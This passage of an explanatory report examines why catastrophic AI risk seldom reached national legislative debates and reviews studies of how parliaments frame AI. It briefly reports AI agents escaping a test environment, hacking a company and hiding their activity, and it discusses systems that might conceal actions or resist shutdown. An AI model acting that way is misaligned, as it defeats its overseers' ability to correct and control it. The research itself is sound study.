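# Why catastrophic AI risk has rarely reached national legislative debate records

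## What a debate record is, and what counts as catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Researchers and the heads of leading AI companies have warned of it publicly since 2023. National legislators talked about AI more each year over the same period, but they seldom raised this risk on the record until 2025. It became prominent in the British Parliament and the US Congress only in 2026.

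The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One member of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, is listed near the top.

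In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments signed a declaration with a similar warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The House of Lords Library quotes this passage in a briefing for peers. The subject was not obscure by the end of that year, so the near-silence of legislators needs some explanation.

### Telling the risks apart

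Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, add that regaining control would have to be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for this outcome: the system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible result. In a slower, "passive" version, people hand so many decisions to machines that nobody really oversees them any more.

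Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This flaw is harmless in a game-playing agent, but the worry is that much more capable systems with the same sort of flaw might conceal what they are doing or resist shutdown because it would interfere with their goal.

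Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term describes a level of ability and doesn't imply harm, so a legislator can talk about superintelligence and express only enthusiasm.

Misuse is a separate category, in which a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist group designing a virus or a criminal writing malicious code. Another category is the harm AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions and deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. Researchers who study parliamentary speech sort speeches into these categories by hand or by machine, which they call coding. The invented sentences below show roughly how a coder would do this.

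| Subject | Invented sentence of speech | Where the trouble comes from | Catastrophic in scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Once it has copied itself across the world's servers, nobody will ever be able to switch it off." | The system, which people cannot stop | Yes |
| Misalignment | "We told the software to shorten waiting lists, and it learned to delete patients." | A goal nobody intended | No |
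| Superintelligence | "Within ten years a machine may outthink every scientist in this country." | No harm mentioned | Not by itself |
| Misuse | "A terrorist with a chatbot could make a plague that kills millions." | A person with bad intentions | Yes |
| Present harm: bias | "This program turns down women whom any fair employer would interview." | Flawed data or design | No |
| Present harm: deepfakes | "Someone put my constituent's face in a pornographic video." | A person with bad intentions | No |

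The coder is asking both how big the harm is and what causes it. "Catastrophic" describes only the size. An AI-assisted plague is therefore a catastrophic AI risk even though it isn't a loss of control, while the deleted patients are a case of misalignment that is far from catastrophic. A study that counts only one of these kinds of case will get a different number from one that counts both.

Real speeches are harder to classify than invented ones. On 10 December 2025, a British MP opened a debate on AI safety by defining the subject as the danger of AI itself injuring or killing people, and in one sentence listed four ways this could happen: "autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escaping human control" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings). That sentence could count as loss of control, misuse or both. A House of Lords speech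 on 29 January 2026 raised a milder version of the problem, moving within a few lines from biological weapons to a warning about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In both cases, a coder who assigns one label to each speech would lose information.

The definitions are also inconsistent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition of loss of control and found none. The bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines it especially broadly, covering a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that might include a customer-service chatbot that issues unauthorised refunds. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded"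 loss of control, where containment is possible but may cost a great deal; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction.

The difference matters for events that have already happened. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal their activity. The senators' wording covers this incident, but the stricter definition apparently does not, because it requires that people cannot regain control except at enormous cost. An MP who discusses the incident is therefore discussing loss of control in one sense, but whether the speech also counts as discussion of *catastrophic* risk depends on what the MP says could happen next.

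### Where legislators speak, and who controls the time

A debate record is the official transcript of what members say in a legislature, such as Hansard in Britain or the Congressional Record in the United States. Neither is strictly verbatim, because Hansard's editors tidy the grammar and members of Congress can insert remarks they never delivered.

The core of the record is plenary debate, in which the whole chamber sits, and individual members control very little of it. In the House of Commons, the government chooses the business on most days, while opposition parties and backbenchers (MPs with no ministerial or party post) get a limited number of days. In the US House, the majority party's leaders set the schedule, though ordinary members can usually get a minute to speak on any subject. The Senate's looser rules let a senator who has the floor talk at length. Germany's Bundestag divides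 time among the party groups roughly by size, and each group picks its speakers, so a member with an unusual worry has to persuade colleagues before raising it in debate.

Britain's Parliament also holds debates outside the main Commons chamber. The AI safety debate of December 2025 took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where backbenchers get most of the time and ministers have to reply. The Lords allow a "question for short debate", and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, obtained one for 8 January 2026 on whether advanced AI would stay "safe and controllable", according to the House of Lords Library. Hansard covers both, but a researcher who downloads only the record of the main Commons chamber would miss them.

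In committees, the chair and members choose the inquiries and call the witnesses, which gives a few interested legislators far more room than they would get on the floor. In Britain, a select committee examines the work of a government department. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) came from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which covers the department responsible for AI. Australia's Senate set up a committee on AI in March 2024 that held six public hearings, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running list of what parliaments do about AI. Witnesses do much of the talking in such hearings, so a warning of extinction in a transcript may not come from a legislator. The transcripts are also separate from the main record. When Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons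 committee on 3 December 2025 that she preferred action in specific areas to "a big all-encompassing bill", her words went into a volume of oral evidence, outside Hansard.

Written questions are the easiest way to raise a subject on the record. A British member needs no speaking slot or colleague's permission, and the minister's department has to answer. In December 2025, one member asked about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", a phrase that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had used in a speech two months before. On the day that question was answered, a minister in the Lords gave another answer that named AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as two separate concerns. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces both exchanges. These replies are carefully drafted and much easier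 to code than speeches. Ministers can also issue written statements whenever they choose. Congress has no real equivalent of the written question to a minister, although members send follow-up questions to hearing witnesses.

The last route is an amendment, a proposed change to a bill. A member can use one to force a discussion even with no hope of winning the vote. In the Commons, though, the chair selects which amendments the House debates, and in the US House the Rules Committee often decides which ones reach the floor. In the Lords, a peer can get nearly any relevant amendment debated. An MP writing for PoliticsHome described proposing a "kill-switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill, meant to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI, and urged the Lords to take it up.

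Most votes follow party lines, but members still have reasons to speak. One is what political scientists call position-taking, in which a member uses a speech to show constituents, local newspapers or campaigners where they stand, whatever the outcome. Members also speak to hold ministers to account, since ministers are expected to keep assurances they give on the record. Sometimes they speak to change a bill, which is slow work and favours people who know the detail.

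Each of these motives gives present harms an advantage. Unlike extinction, deepfakes already have victims, who live in members' constituencies and may have written to them about it. In the Inter-Parliamentary Union's list of parliamentary actions, the entries for Argentina, Austria, Bahrain, Belgium, Chile, Colombia and Cyprus all mention proposals or laws on deepfakes. The list is little guide to how long anyone spoke, but it gives a fair idea of which AI problems legislators find easy to take up.

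### Framing, salience and focusing events

Much of the research on parliamentary speech rests on the idea of a frame, a selective way of presenting an issue. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman shows how strong the effect can be with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die. Frames also work by leaving things out. If a minister presents AI as a race for growth, the natural remedy is investment, and the question of whether anyone can control the technology never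 comes up. Studies of AI debates therefore often separate a speech's diagnostic frame, which covers what AI means (a threat, an opportunity), from its response frame, which covers what to do (regulate, invest, train, compensate).

Salience, in the study of legislatures, is the share of all speech that an issue takes up. (Entman uses the word more narrowly, for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience.) The idea comes from research on party manifestos. *Measuring issue importance for political parties using LLMs* traces it to 1987 work by Ian Budge and others, and Budge (1992), in *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, contrasts "saliency" theories with confrontational ones. Confrontational theories hold that parties take opposite sides of the same question, while saliency theory holds that each party mostly talks about the subjects on which voters already trust it. The evidence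 is mixed. *How parties compete for votes* tested saliency theory on Austrian manifestos from 2002, 2006 and 2008 and found that parties do overemphasise the issues they "own", but that in most cases they still confront one another directly. Even this weaker version of the theory matters here, because no party obviously owns the risk of human extinction, so none has an obvious reason to bring it up.

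A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997 to events that are sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, and known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues give the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a clear case, since it broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States, however, regularly draw attention without leading to a law. The concept fits slow crises poorly. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020 and concluded that even COVID-19, which took over the agenda, was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it built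 up over weeks and experts had expected something like it. Before 2026, the case that AI could cause a catastrophe looked more like a slow crisis, with expert warnings and test results accumulating but no single day on which everybody noticed. The Hugging Face incident is a better candidate for a focusing event.

### Five explanations for the silence

Legislators may have been unaware of catastrophic AI risk, or too unsure of the technical details to discuss it. Or they may have heard the warnings and decided that harms already reaching their constituents deserved the time. National competition may also have kept the subject out of debate, since a government that sees AI as a race is unlikely to welcome arguments for slowing down. Party habit may have had the same effect if parties fit every new technology into their existing disputes about markets, workers or immigration, which leave little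 room for extinction. Some of the silence may also come from incomplete counting, if researchers searched main chamber debates for a few terms while members raised the matter in committees and written questions.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the mix probably differs between countries. But they imply different things about what would bring catastrophic AI risk into the debate record. If ignorance was the main cause, briefing members should have worked even before anything went wrong. If legislators were setting priorities sensibly, they should have changed what they debated when the evidence changed. If competition or party habit was the cause, the old frames should persist despite a good deal of new evidence. If the counting missed speeches, a wider search should find them.

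## How parliaments frame AI in their debates

Five main studies of parliamentary records, which together cover 2014 to April 2026, give a fairly good picture of how legislators talk about AI. The studies cover different chambers and use different methods, but most find that members present AI as something their country needs more of, or as something that regulation can manage. Neither frame leaves an obvious opening for the idea that people might lose control of the technology altogether.

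### Before ChatGPT

Two of the five studies cover the years before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They show how legislators were used to talking about AI when the public warnings came in 2023, but not how they reacted to those warnings.

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, studied Germany in the year before and the year after its government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018. Of the 6,421 statements they analysed, fewer than a third (2,081) come from parliament, while 3,762 come from a public consultation on the strategy and 578 from two newspapers. For the parliamentary part, they searched Bundestag transcripts from November 2017 to November 2019, found 88 that mentioned AI and algorithms, and extracted 356 speeches that clearly referred to AI. For each statement in these speeches, they recorded the speaker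 and the policy issue the speaker connected with AI.

The list of issues came from the Comparative Agendas Project, an international scheme that gives researchers a common set of fields, such as health, labour and transport, for classifying political attention. If a member mentioned hospitals four times in one speech, Lemke and colleagues counted health once, so that repetition didn't distort the result.

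Across parliament, consultation and press, most speakers defined AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and linked it to government operations, international cooperation and the economy. Consumer protection, labour and education seemed to matter less. In the hand-coded Bundestag speeches, every party tied AI closely to technology and domestic commerce. Lemke and colleagues also ran a word count over the same debates and found a somewhat different order, with government operations and international cooperation first and civil rights, labour and education also prominent. The results probably differ because a word count includes every passing reference to an agency or a foreign partner, while a human coder considers how the speaker relates it to AI.

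Lemke and colleagues conclude that nobody had clearly settled what kind of problem AI was. They contrast it with nuclear power, which a government can handle within energy and environment policy. AI touched nearly every field, and specialists in each field dealt with the part that concerned them. In the newspapers, for instance, the German health ministry discussed AI only as a health matter and the transport ministry only as a transport matter. The governing coalition had chosen to work this way, while the opposition Liberals and Greens wanted a separate digital ministry. Under such an arrangement, no minister is responsible for a danger that belongs to no particular field, and probably few members of parliament regard it as their subject.

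The other early study is a doctoral thesis by Frans af Malmborg, a social scientist who examined political documents and debates in the EU, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Af Malmborg studied Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, from 2016 to 2022 and found hardly any disagreement between the parties. Everybody wanted more AI, though for different reasons. A liberal argued that it would bring growth, and an environmentalist argued that it could free up time for workers. "I find almost no one asking critical questions," af Malmborg says in the University of Agder's press release about the thesis, *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* (2025).

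Sweden's Riksdag was silent on catastrophic AI risk, but almost nobody there raised privacy, labour rights or the climate either. So in Sweden, at least, attention to present harms did not crowd out the larger danger. Af Malmborg adds that politicians saw AI as inevitable and beyond political control, and so left it to the market and EU rules. More critical voices have appeared since ChatGPT's release.

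Some of this evidence comes from documents more formal than debates. One article in the thesis draws on 115 reports and opinions from the Swedish parliament, according to *Decision-making in the face of uncertainty* (2023), AI Lund's announcement of a seminar af Malmborg gave at Lund University. Af Malmborg examined what future risks and opportunities these texts associated with AI, what actions they proposed, and how they justified them. People who draft such documents tend to look for wording that everyone can accept, so the texts might make parliament look more united than it is. However, Swedish newspapers give a similar picture. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examines opinion articles in leading papers since the early 2010s and finds preliminary support for the view that academics led the country's AI debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

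### More talk, much the same story

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied debates in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. In all four, members talked about AI far more after ChatGPT came out, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. This differs from the Swedish debates, where hardly anyone had voiced concerns.

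"Ethics and regulation" is a broad category, however, partly because of the method used to produce it. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Suter and colleagues combined a program, BERTopic, with two coders working independently. BERTopic turns each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups passages with similar numbers. It doesn't interpret the groups, so the two coders sorted them into themes that a reader could understand.

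Topic modelling works well for common subjects but less well for rare ones, since a few scattered remarks about extinction may be too few to form their own group and will end up in a larger one or in none. Even common subjects can produce muddled groups. When Golpayegani and colleagues ran BERTopic on eight EU policy documents, they got 227 groups of passages, about 14 per cent of which were too incoherent to name. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, makes the more basic criticism that such programs often can't tell a frame from a set of words that merely appear together. For example, a speech praising the AI Act and one attacking it share most of their vocabulary.

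One study at first seems to contradict the finding of a surge. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament from 2020 to 2024, when it debated and adopted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed remarkably stable throughout and that even ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to CAIS's summary, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (CAIS here is a German institute for internet research, unconnected with the Center for AI Safety.)

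A narrative here means a small story inside a political text, with a setting, characters and a plot. The European Parliament's narratives were set in particular policy areas, such as security and surveillance, or in global competition. Their characters were mostly heroes and beneficiaries, and their moral was usually that politicians can govern AI effectively if they coordinate their rules. A warning about loss of control would need different characters, at least some of them victims, and could not assume that the rules will work.

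Both findings can be true because Suter and colleagues measured how much members talked and on what subjects, while Goldmann and Plümer looked at the kind of story members told. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so by the time ChatGPT arrived, the Parliament already had a bill about ethics and regulation and a settled way of discussing it, and members could say much more along the same lines. ChatGPT's release was as sudden as a focusing event, but it had caused no obvious harm. At least in the European Parliament, it seems to have increased the amount of talk about AI without changing the kind of story members told.

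In a companion paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann compares the European Parliament with the Bundestag. He hand-coded about 1,400 narratives from 18 European Parliament documents (2020 to 2024) and 25 Bundestag documents (2018 to 2024). In the preliminary findings, the most common plot in both parliaments was a "story of control", in which AI brings difficulties but the right policies can manage them. "Control" here means control by legislators, who take for granted that they have it. Someone who warns of losing control of AI is therefore disputing the premise of the most common story, which is harder than adding another risk to a list.

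In the European Parliament, the second most common plot was "rising", in which things get better, while in the Bundestag it was "decline". The German debates were gloomier, but not necessarily about the dangers of AI. A speech about Germany falling behind China is also a story of decline, and its natural remedy is more AI.

### Thirty-three parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is by far the largest study. It covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, excluding procedural remarks and anything the chair said. The countries include most of western Europe as well as the United States, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. Chueri and Törnberg chose parliaments whose official records they could split into individual speeches, so this isn't a random sample of the world's legislatures. To keep the countries comparable,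 they used plenary debates from each parliament's lower or only house.

All of the data were collected to study how politicians talk about AI and work, which affects what one can conclude from them about catastrophic risk.

Chueri and Törnberg compiled dictionaries in many languages of terms for AI, automation and related algorithmic technology, and used them to search all the speeches. This gave 19,411 candidates, about 1.3 per cent of the total. They made the search broad on purpose, because a later check can remove irrelevant speeches but can't recover ones the search missed. As a result, some "AI speeches" may be about factory robots or the algorithms behind social media.

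Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, then classified every candidate speech in its original language by whether it concerned work. Chueri and Törnberg called a speech directly relevant if it explicitly connected AI with topics such as jobs, wages, skills or control in the workplace, and indirectly relevant if the connection was looser, for example through productivity. The model classified 5,317 speeches as relevant, 3,076 of them directly. It then labelled each speech's diagnostic frame (threat or opportunity) and its response frame. A speech could get two labels of each kind, because many politicians say that AI will destroy some jobs and create others. The model's input left out the speaker's party and whether that party was in government, so party stereotypes were less likely to affect the labels.

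Chueri and Törnberg compared the language model's labels with those of human coders on 728 speeches. On 538 of them, the model's relevance labels matched the lead coder's 97.8 per cent of the time. Its labels for diagnosis and response scored 0.893 and 0.878 on micro-F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels and on which 1 is perfect. A second coder labelled the other 190 speeches, a stress test full of borderline cases and rare categories. Agreement about relevance fell to 85.8 per cent on these, and the score for responses fell to 0.828. These results are good enough to justify some trust in the totals, but they don't show how many speeches the dictionaries missed at the start.

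The share of speeches containing AI terms from the search dictionaries rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. That is an increase of about 60 per cent, from a very low base. The dictionaries may have missed some mentions of AI.

The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in early 2026. These figures imply that speeches about AI and work rose from roughly 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all parliamentary speech, while AI speeches on every other subject rose from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent. Work therefore accounted for around three-fifths of the growth in AI's share of parliamentary speech, and all other subjects, from deepfakes and drones to human extinction, accounted for the rest.

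### What members wanted to do

Political scientists who study automation have usually expected machines to displace workers first and politicians to argue afterwards about how to compensate them. Chueri and Törnberg found almost none of this. They sorted the proposals in the 5,317 speeches into four kinds of response:

| Response | What it includes | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
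| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, workers' rights, limits on surveillance, bans and moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

More than half of all the proposals aimed to speed AI up. The ranking of proposal types stays the same when Chueri and Törnberg count only the directly relevant speeches, although compensation's share is slightly larger, and when they leave out Singapore and Taiwan, the two parliaments that talked most about AI and work. Party families raise the subject about equally often but differ widely in whether they call AI a threat.

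The policies members asked for largely matched how they described AI. Those who described it as a threat to work tended to ask for regulation, and those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly asked for investment. We would expect this from Entman's account of framing, and it suggests that a speaker makes the important choice early, when deciding what kind of issue AI is.

Chueri and Törnberg also used a computer to group short summaries of the speeches, to see what members had in mind under each heading. They tested their main labels against human coders but not these groups, which they treat as a guide to interpretation. Of the talk of threats, 53.1 per cent was about losing jobs and income, 19.5 per cent about control in the workplace, 12.5 per cent about gaps in skills, and the remaining 14.8 per cent about falling behind in the AI economy. Speakers in this last group feared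 having too little AI, so "threat" doesn't always mean worry about AI itself. The most common opportunities were competitiveness and innovation (37.8 per cent), followed by productivity, new jobs and relief for labour shortages (34.9 per cent).

The largest part of the regulation category (36.1 per cent) concerned copyright, the media and the creative professions. Safeguards against losing jobs made up 27.2 per cent, and rules meant to be compatible with innovation 23.7 per cent. The smallest part, at 13.0 per cent, combined the management of workers by algorithm, protections for platform workers such as delivery riders, and human oversight. In debates about work, "human oversight" generally means that a person should check an automated decision about an employee. This differs from AI safety researchers' concern about systems that resist correction, so the phrase in a transcript is poor evidence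 that a member has that concern in mind.

Enablement was as much about the state as about business. Growth and national investment accounted for 39.1 per cent of it, and help with adoption, productivity and the capacity of public services for another 31.3 per cent. Compensation was rare, with only 125 mentions, all of them about income support or shorter working hours. A member of Canada's New Democratic Party argued in 2025 that AI can replace workers and called for employment insurance and income support. In a more typical speech that year, a British Labour politician accepted that AI would displace some workers and offered them free AI training.

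These percentages cover only speeches about work, because Chueri and Törnberg labelled frames only in those. The other 14,094 candidate speeches count towards the rise in attention but not towards the 55.2 per cent, so a speech about human extinction that never mentioned jobs would be left out of that percentage.

### How countries differ

National contrasts are sharpest among the four legislatures that Suter and colleagues compared. The distinctive theme in the US Congress was defence. Members in Singapore linked AI to economic innovation and to preparing the workforce, while the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. The Swiss Federal Assembly said little about AI, and most of that concerned regulation. Suter and colleagues attribute these differences to national and geopolitical priorities.

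Each of these frames would make room for a different part of catastrophic risk. An AI-assisted biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid fits easily into a defence frame, because both involve an enemy. A domestic system that escapes its own developers fits less well. An ethical frame already has terms for human oversight and accountability, though European legislators have mostly used them to discuss discrimination and privacy. A debate about growth and skills has little room for either danger. This is an inference from the frames, and the later British and American debates will provide a harder test of it.

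Singapore's emphasis on the workforce also appears in the larger study, where its parliament and Taiwan's devoted the greatest share of their speeches to AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg found that members in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were relatively likely to call AI a threat to work, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany described it as an opportunity far more often than as a threat. Investment was still the most common main response in most countries, and compensation was marginal almost everywhere, so the national differences were a matter of degree.

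These country profiles are fragile. The 5,317 speeches average about 160 per parliament, and Chueri and Törnberg show a profile for any country with at least 25 clear diagnoses and 20 clear responses. With numbers that small, a single debate about delivery riders could change a country's position. Chueri and Törnberg also urge caution with national rankings because parliaments differ in their rules and in how they keep transcripts.

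Findings about Germany vary with the question studied. German legislators are among the optimists in Chueri and Törnberg's data on AI and work, but in Goldmann's study of AI in general, the Bundestag's second most common story was one of decline. The studies also covered different years. German members may have combined the two ideas, telling a story of national decline in which AI was the way out. Neither study alone is enough to call German legislators optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

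Another problem with counting countries is that several European parliaments may say the same thing without having reached it independently. Af Malmborg thinks most Nordic AI policy is essentially a copy of the EU's, with local touches (in Sweden, ties to companies such as Volvo and Ikea). *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, by af Malmborg and Trondal, describes how the European Commission supplies a frame and uses it to nudge governments towards EU policy. The Nordic countries, including Norway, which is not an EU member, adopted the frame but put it into practice differently, depending on what their administrations could manage. Agreement among European parliaments is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because if the frame they borrowed had no place for catastrophic risk, they would all have been silent for the same reason.

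### Whether anyone coded for catastrophe

Researchers can only report the frames that their coding scheme distinguishes. Kubli's study, which is mainly a test of method, had a language model suggest frames for 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mentioned AI, a total of 19,538 sentences. Kubli merged and pruned the model's 83 suggestions to eleven frames, including "AI Benefits", "AI Ethics", "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns". A sentence about biased hiring and a sentence about human extinction would both count as risks under this scheme, and the labels would not distinguish them.

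Two research assistants coded 1,250 sentences using broad frames and agreed only moderately on which frame a sentence contained, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference between an AI risk and an AI concern isn't obvious. The model matched the human labels 79 per cent of the time, but its precision was only 0.40, and Kubli found that it sometimes overgeneralised and confused neighbouring frames. Finer categories would be more informative about catastrophic risk, but coders would probably disagree about them more.

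Suppose a member of parliament had warned of an AI system that nobody could switch off. Lemke and colleagues would have had to classify the warning under an established policy field, most likely technology. In Suter and colleagues' data, it would probably have fallen into a larger group on regulation or ethics. Goldmann would have recorded its plot and perhaps its victims. Chueri and Törnberg's dictionaries would have picked up the speech, but the model would then have excluded it because it was not about work. Af Malmborg, who looked for expected risks of any kind, might have been the most likely to notice it, but was reading texts from before the warnings became prominent.

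The table lists these studies by the first year each one covers. In the last column, "headline" means the frames or narratives that the researchers report as their main results.

| Study | Chambers | Years | Leading frames | Did catastrophic risk have its own code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and colleagues | US Congress, European Parliament, Singapore, Switzerland | 2014–2024 | Ethics and regulation; also defence (US) and the economy and workforce (Singapore) | None among the headline frames |
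| Af Malmborg's thesis (University of Agder) | Swedish Riksdag, with documents and debates from the EU and other Nordic countries | 2016–2022 for the Riksdag | More AI, for growth and efficiency | None among the headline frames; coded future risks in general |
| Lemke and colleagues | German Bundestag, with a consultation and two newspapers | 2017–2019 | Technology and innovation, commerce, government operations | No; codes were existing policy fields |
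| Goldmann | European Parliament and Bundestag | 2018–2024 | Stories of control, then "rising" (European Parliament) or "decline" (Bundestag) | None among the headline narratives |
| Goldmann and Plümer (CAIS) | European Parliament | 2020–2024 | AI as governable through coordinated regulation | None among the headline narratives |
| Chueri and Törnberg | 33 national parliaments, lower or single house | January 2023–April 2026 | Investment and adoption, in speeches on AI and work | No; coded only threats and opportunities for work |

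## How rare talk of catastrophic risk is, and what the counts miss

There appears to be no published count, for one country or for many, of how often members of a national legislature mention loss of control, human extinction or superintelligence, though one may exist. Counts of mentions of AI in general are easy to find, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has published them for years. Its *2021 AI Index Report* found that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the 115th Congress and the 116th, which sat in 2019 and 2020. Its *Policy and Governance* gives 1,889 mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before. These totals don't separate warnings about extinction from other mentions of AI, such as praise for a new data centre.

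The counts also depend heavily on the researcher's method. Chueri and Törnberg found 19,411 candidate speeches in 33 parliaments, or about 5,800 a year. That is roughly three times Stanford's figure for 2024, though they covered fewer than half as many countries. Their deliberately broad search terms probably explain part of the gap. Because two careful teams can differ this much when counting talk of AI, counts of a rarer topic within it, such as catastrophic risk, deserve a good deal of suspicion.

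### An upper limit

The 33-parliament data still put a ceiling on how common these warnings could be. A member who warns about AI will nearly always use a word for AI, so most such warnings in those chambers should be among the 19,411 candidate speeches, which make up 1.28 per cent of all 1,514,950 speeches. If 1 in 20 of the candidates raised loss of control, a share assumed here only to show the scale, that would be about 970 speeches, or 0.06 per cent of the total, and the average parliament would have heard fewer than one a month.

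| Assumed share of AI speeches that raise loss of control | Number of speeches | Share of all speeches | Average per parliament over 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 190 | 0.01% | 6 |
| 1 in 20 | about 970 | 0.06% | 29 |
| 1 in 5 | about 3,880 | 0.26% | 118 |

Even the last row, which seems far too generous, puts catastrophic risk at about a quarter of one per cent of parliamentary speech. The percentages are tiny mainly because AI is a small part of what parliaments discuss. Speeches about AI and work, the best-studied theme, make up only 0.35 per cent over the same period. Since almost any AI topic is rare by that standard, the share of *AI speeches* that raise catastrophic risk would be more informative, but the table has to assume that share.

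The closest thing to a measurement comes from the American states. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks mentioned in reports by state AI committees with those in research papers, mostly on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Only 13 per cent of the committee reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the papers. The two were almost level on misinformation, at 44 and 46 per cent, so the committees were willing to write about other risks.

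The 13 per cent figure cannot be applied to national debates. The category covers mostly misuse and may not include a system that escapes its developers. A committee report also has many pages in which to mention a danger once, while a speech may last three minutes. Both differences suggest that the share of speeches about loss of control was lower than 13 per cent, but how much lower is unknown.

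### Why a quick machine count would mislead

Asking a language model which of the 19,411 candidates raise loss of control would be cheap, but the resulting count could easily be twice the true figure.

If 2 per cent of the candidates, or 388 speeches, raise catastrophic risk and the model finds 95 per cent of them (its recall), it flags 369 speeches correctly. If it also flags 2 per cent of the other 19,023 speeches (its false-positive rate), it adds 380 wrong flags, so about half of its roughly 750 flags are wrong.

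On AI and work, the same model would be right about 95 per cent of the speeches it flagged. That theme covers 5,317 of the candidates, so the model would flag about 5,050 speeches correctly and only about 280 wrongly. It does better here with the same skill because there are more real cases to find and fewer other speeches to flag by mistake.

These error rates are close to what a good model achieves. On their main test of 538 speeches, Chueri and Törnberg report recall of 95.7 per cent and precision (the share of flags that are right) of 96.9 per cent. From these figures, the model seems to have wrongly accepted about 5 of 375 irrelevant speeches, a false-positive rate of 1.3 per cent. Precision was this high because the theme tested was common. For a rare theme such as loss of control, the same false-positive rate would make about four in ten flags wrong.

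A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. If the model flags *F* speeches out of *N*, with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

true number ≈ (*F* − *fN*) / (*r* − *f*)

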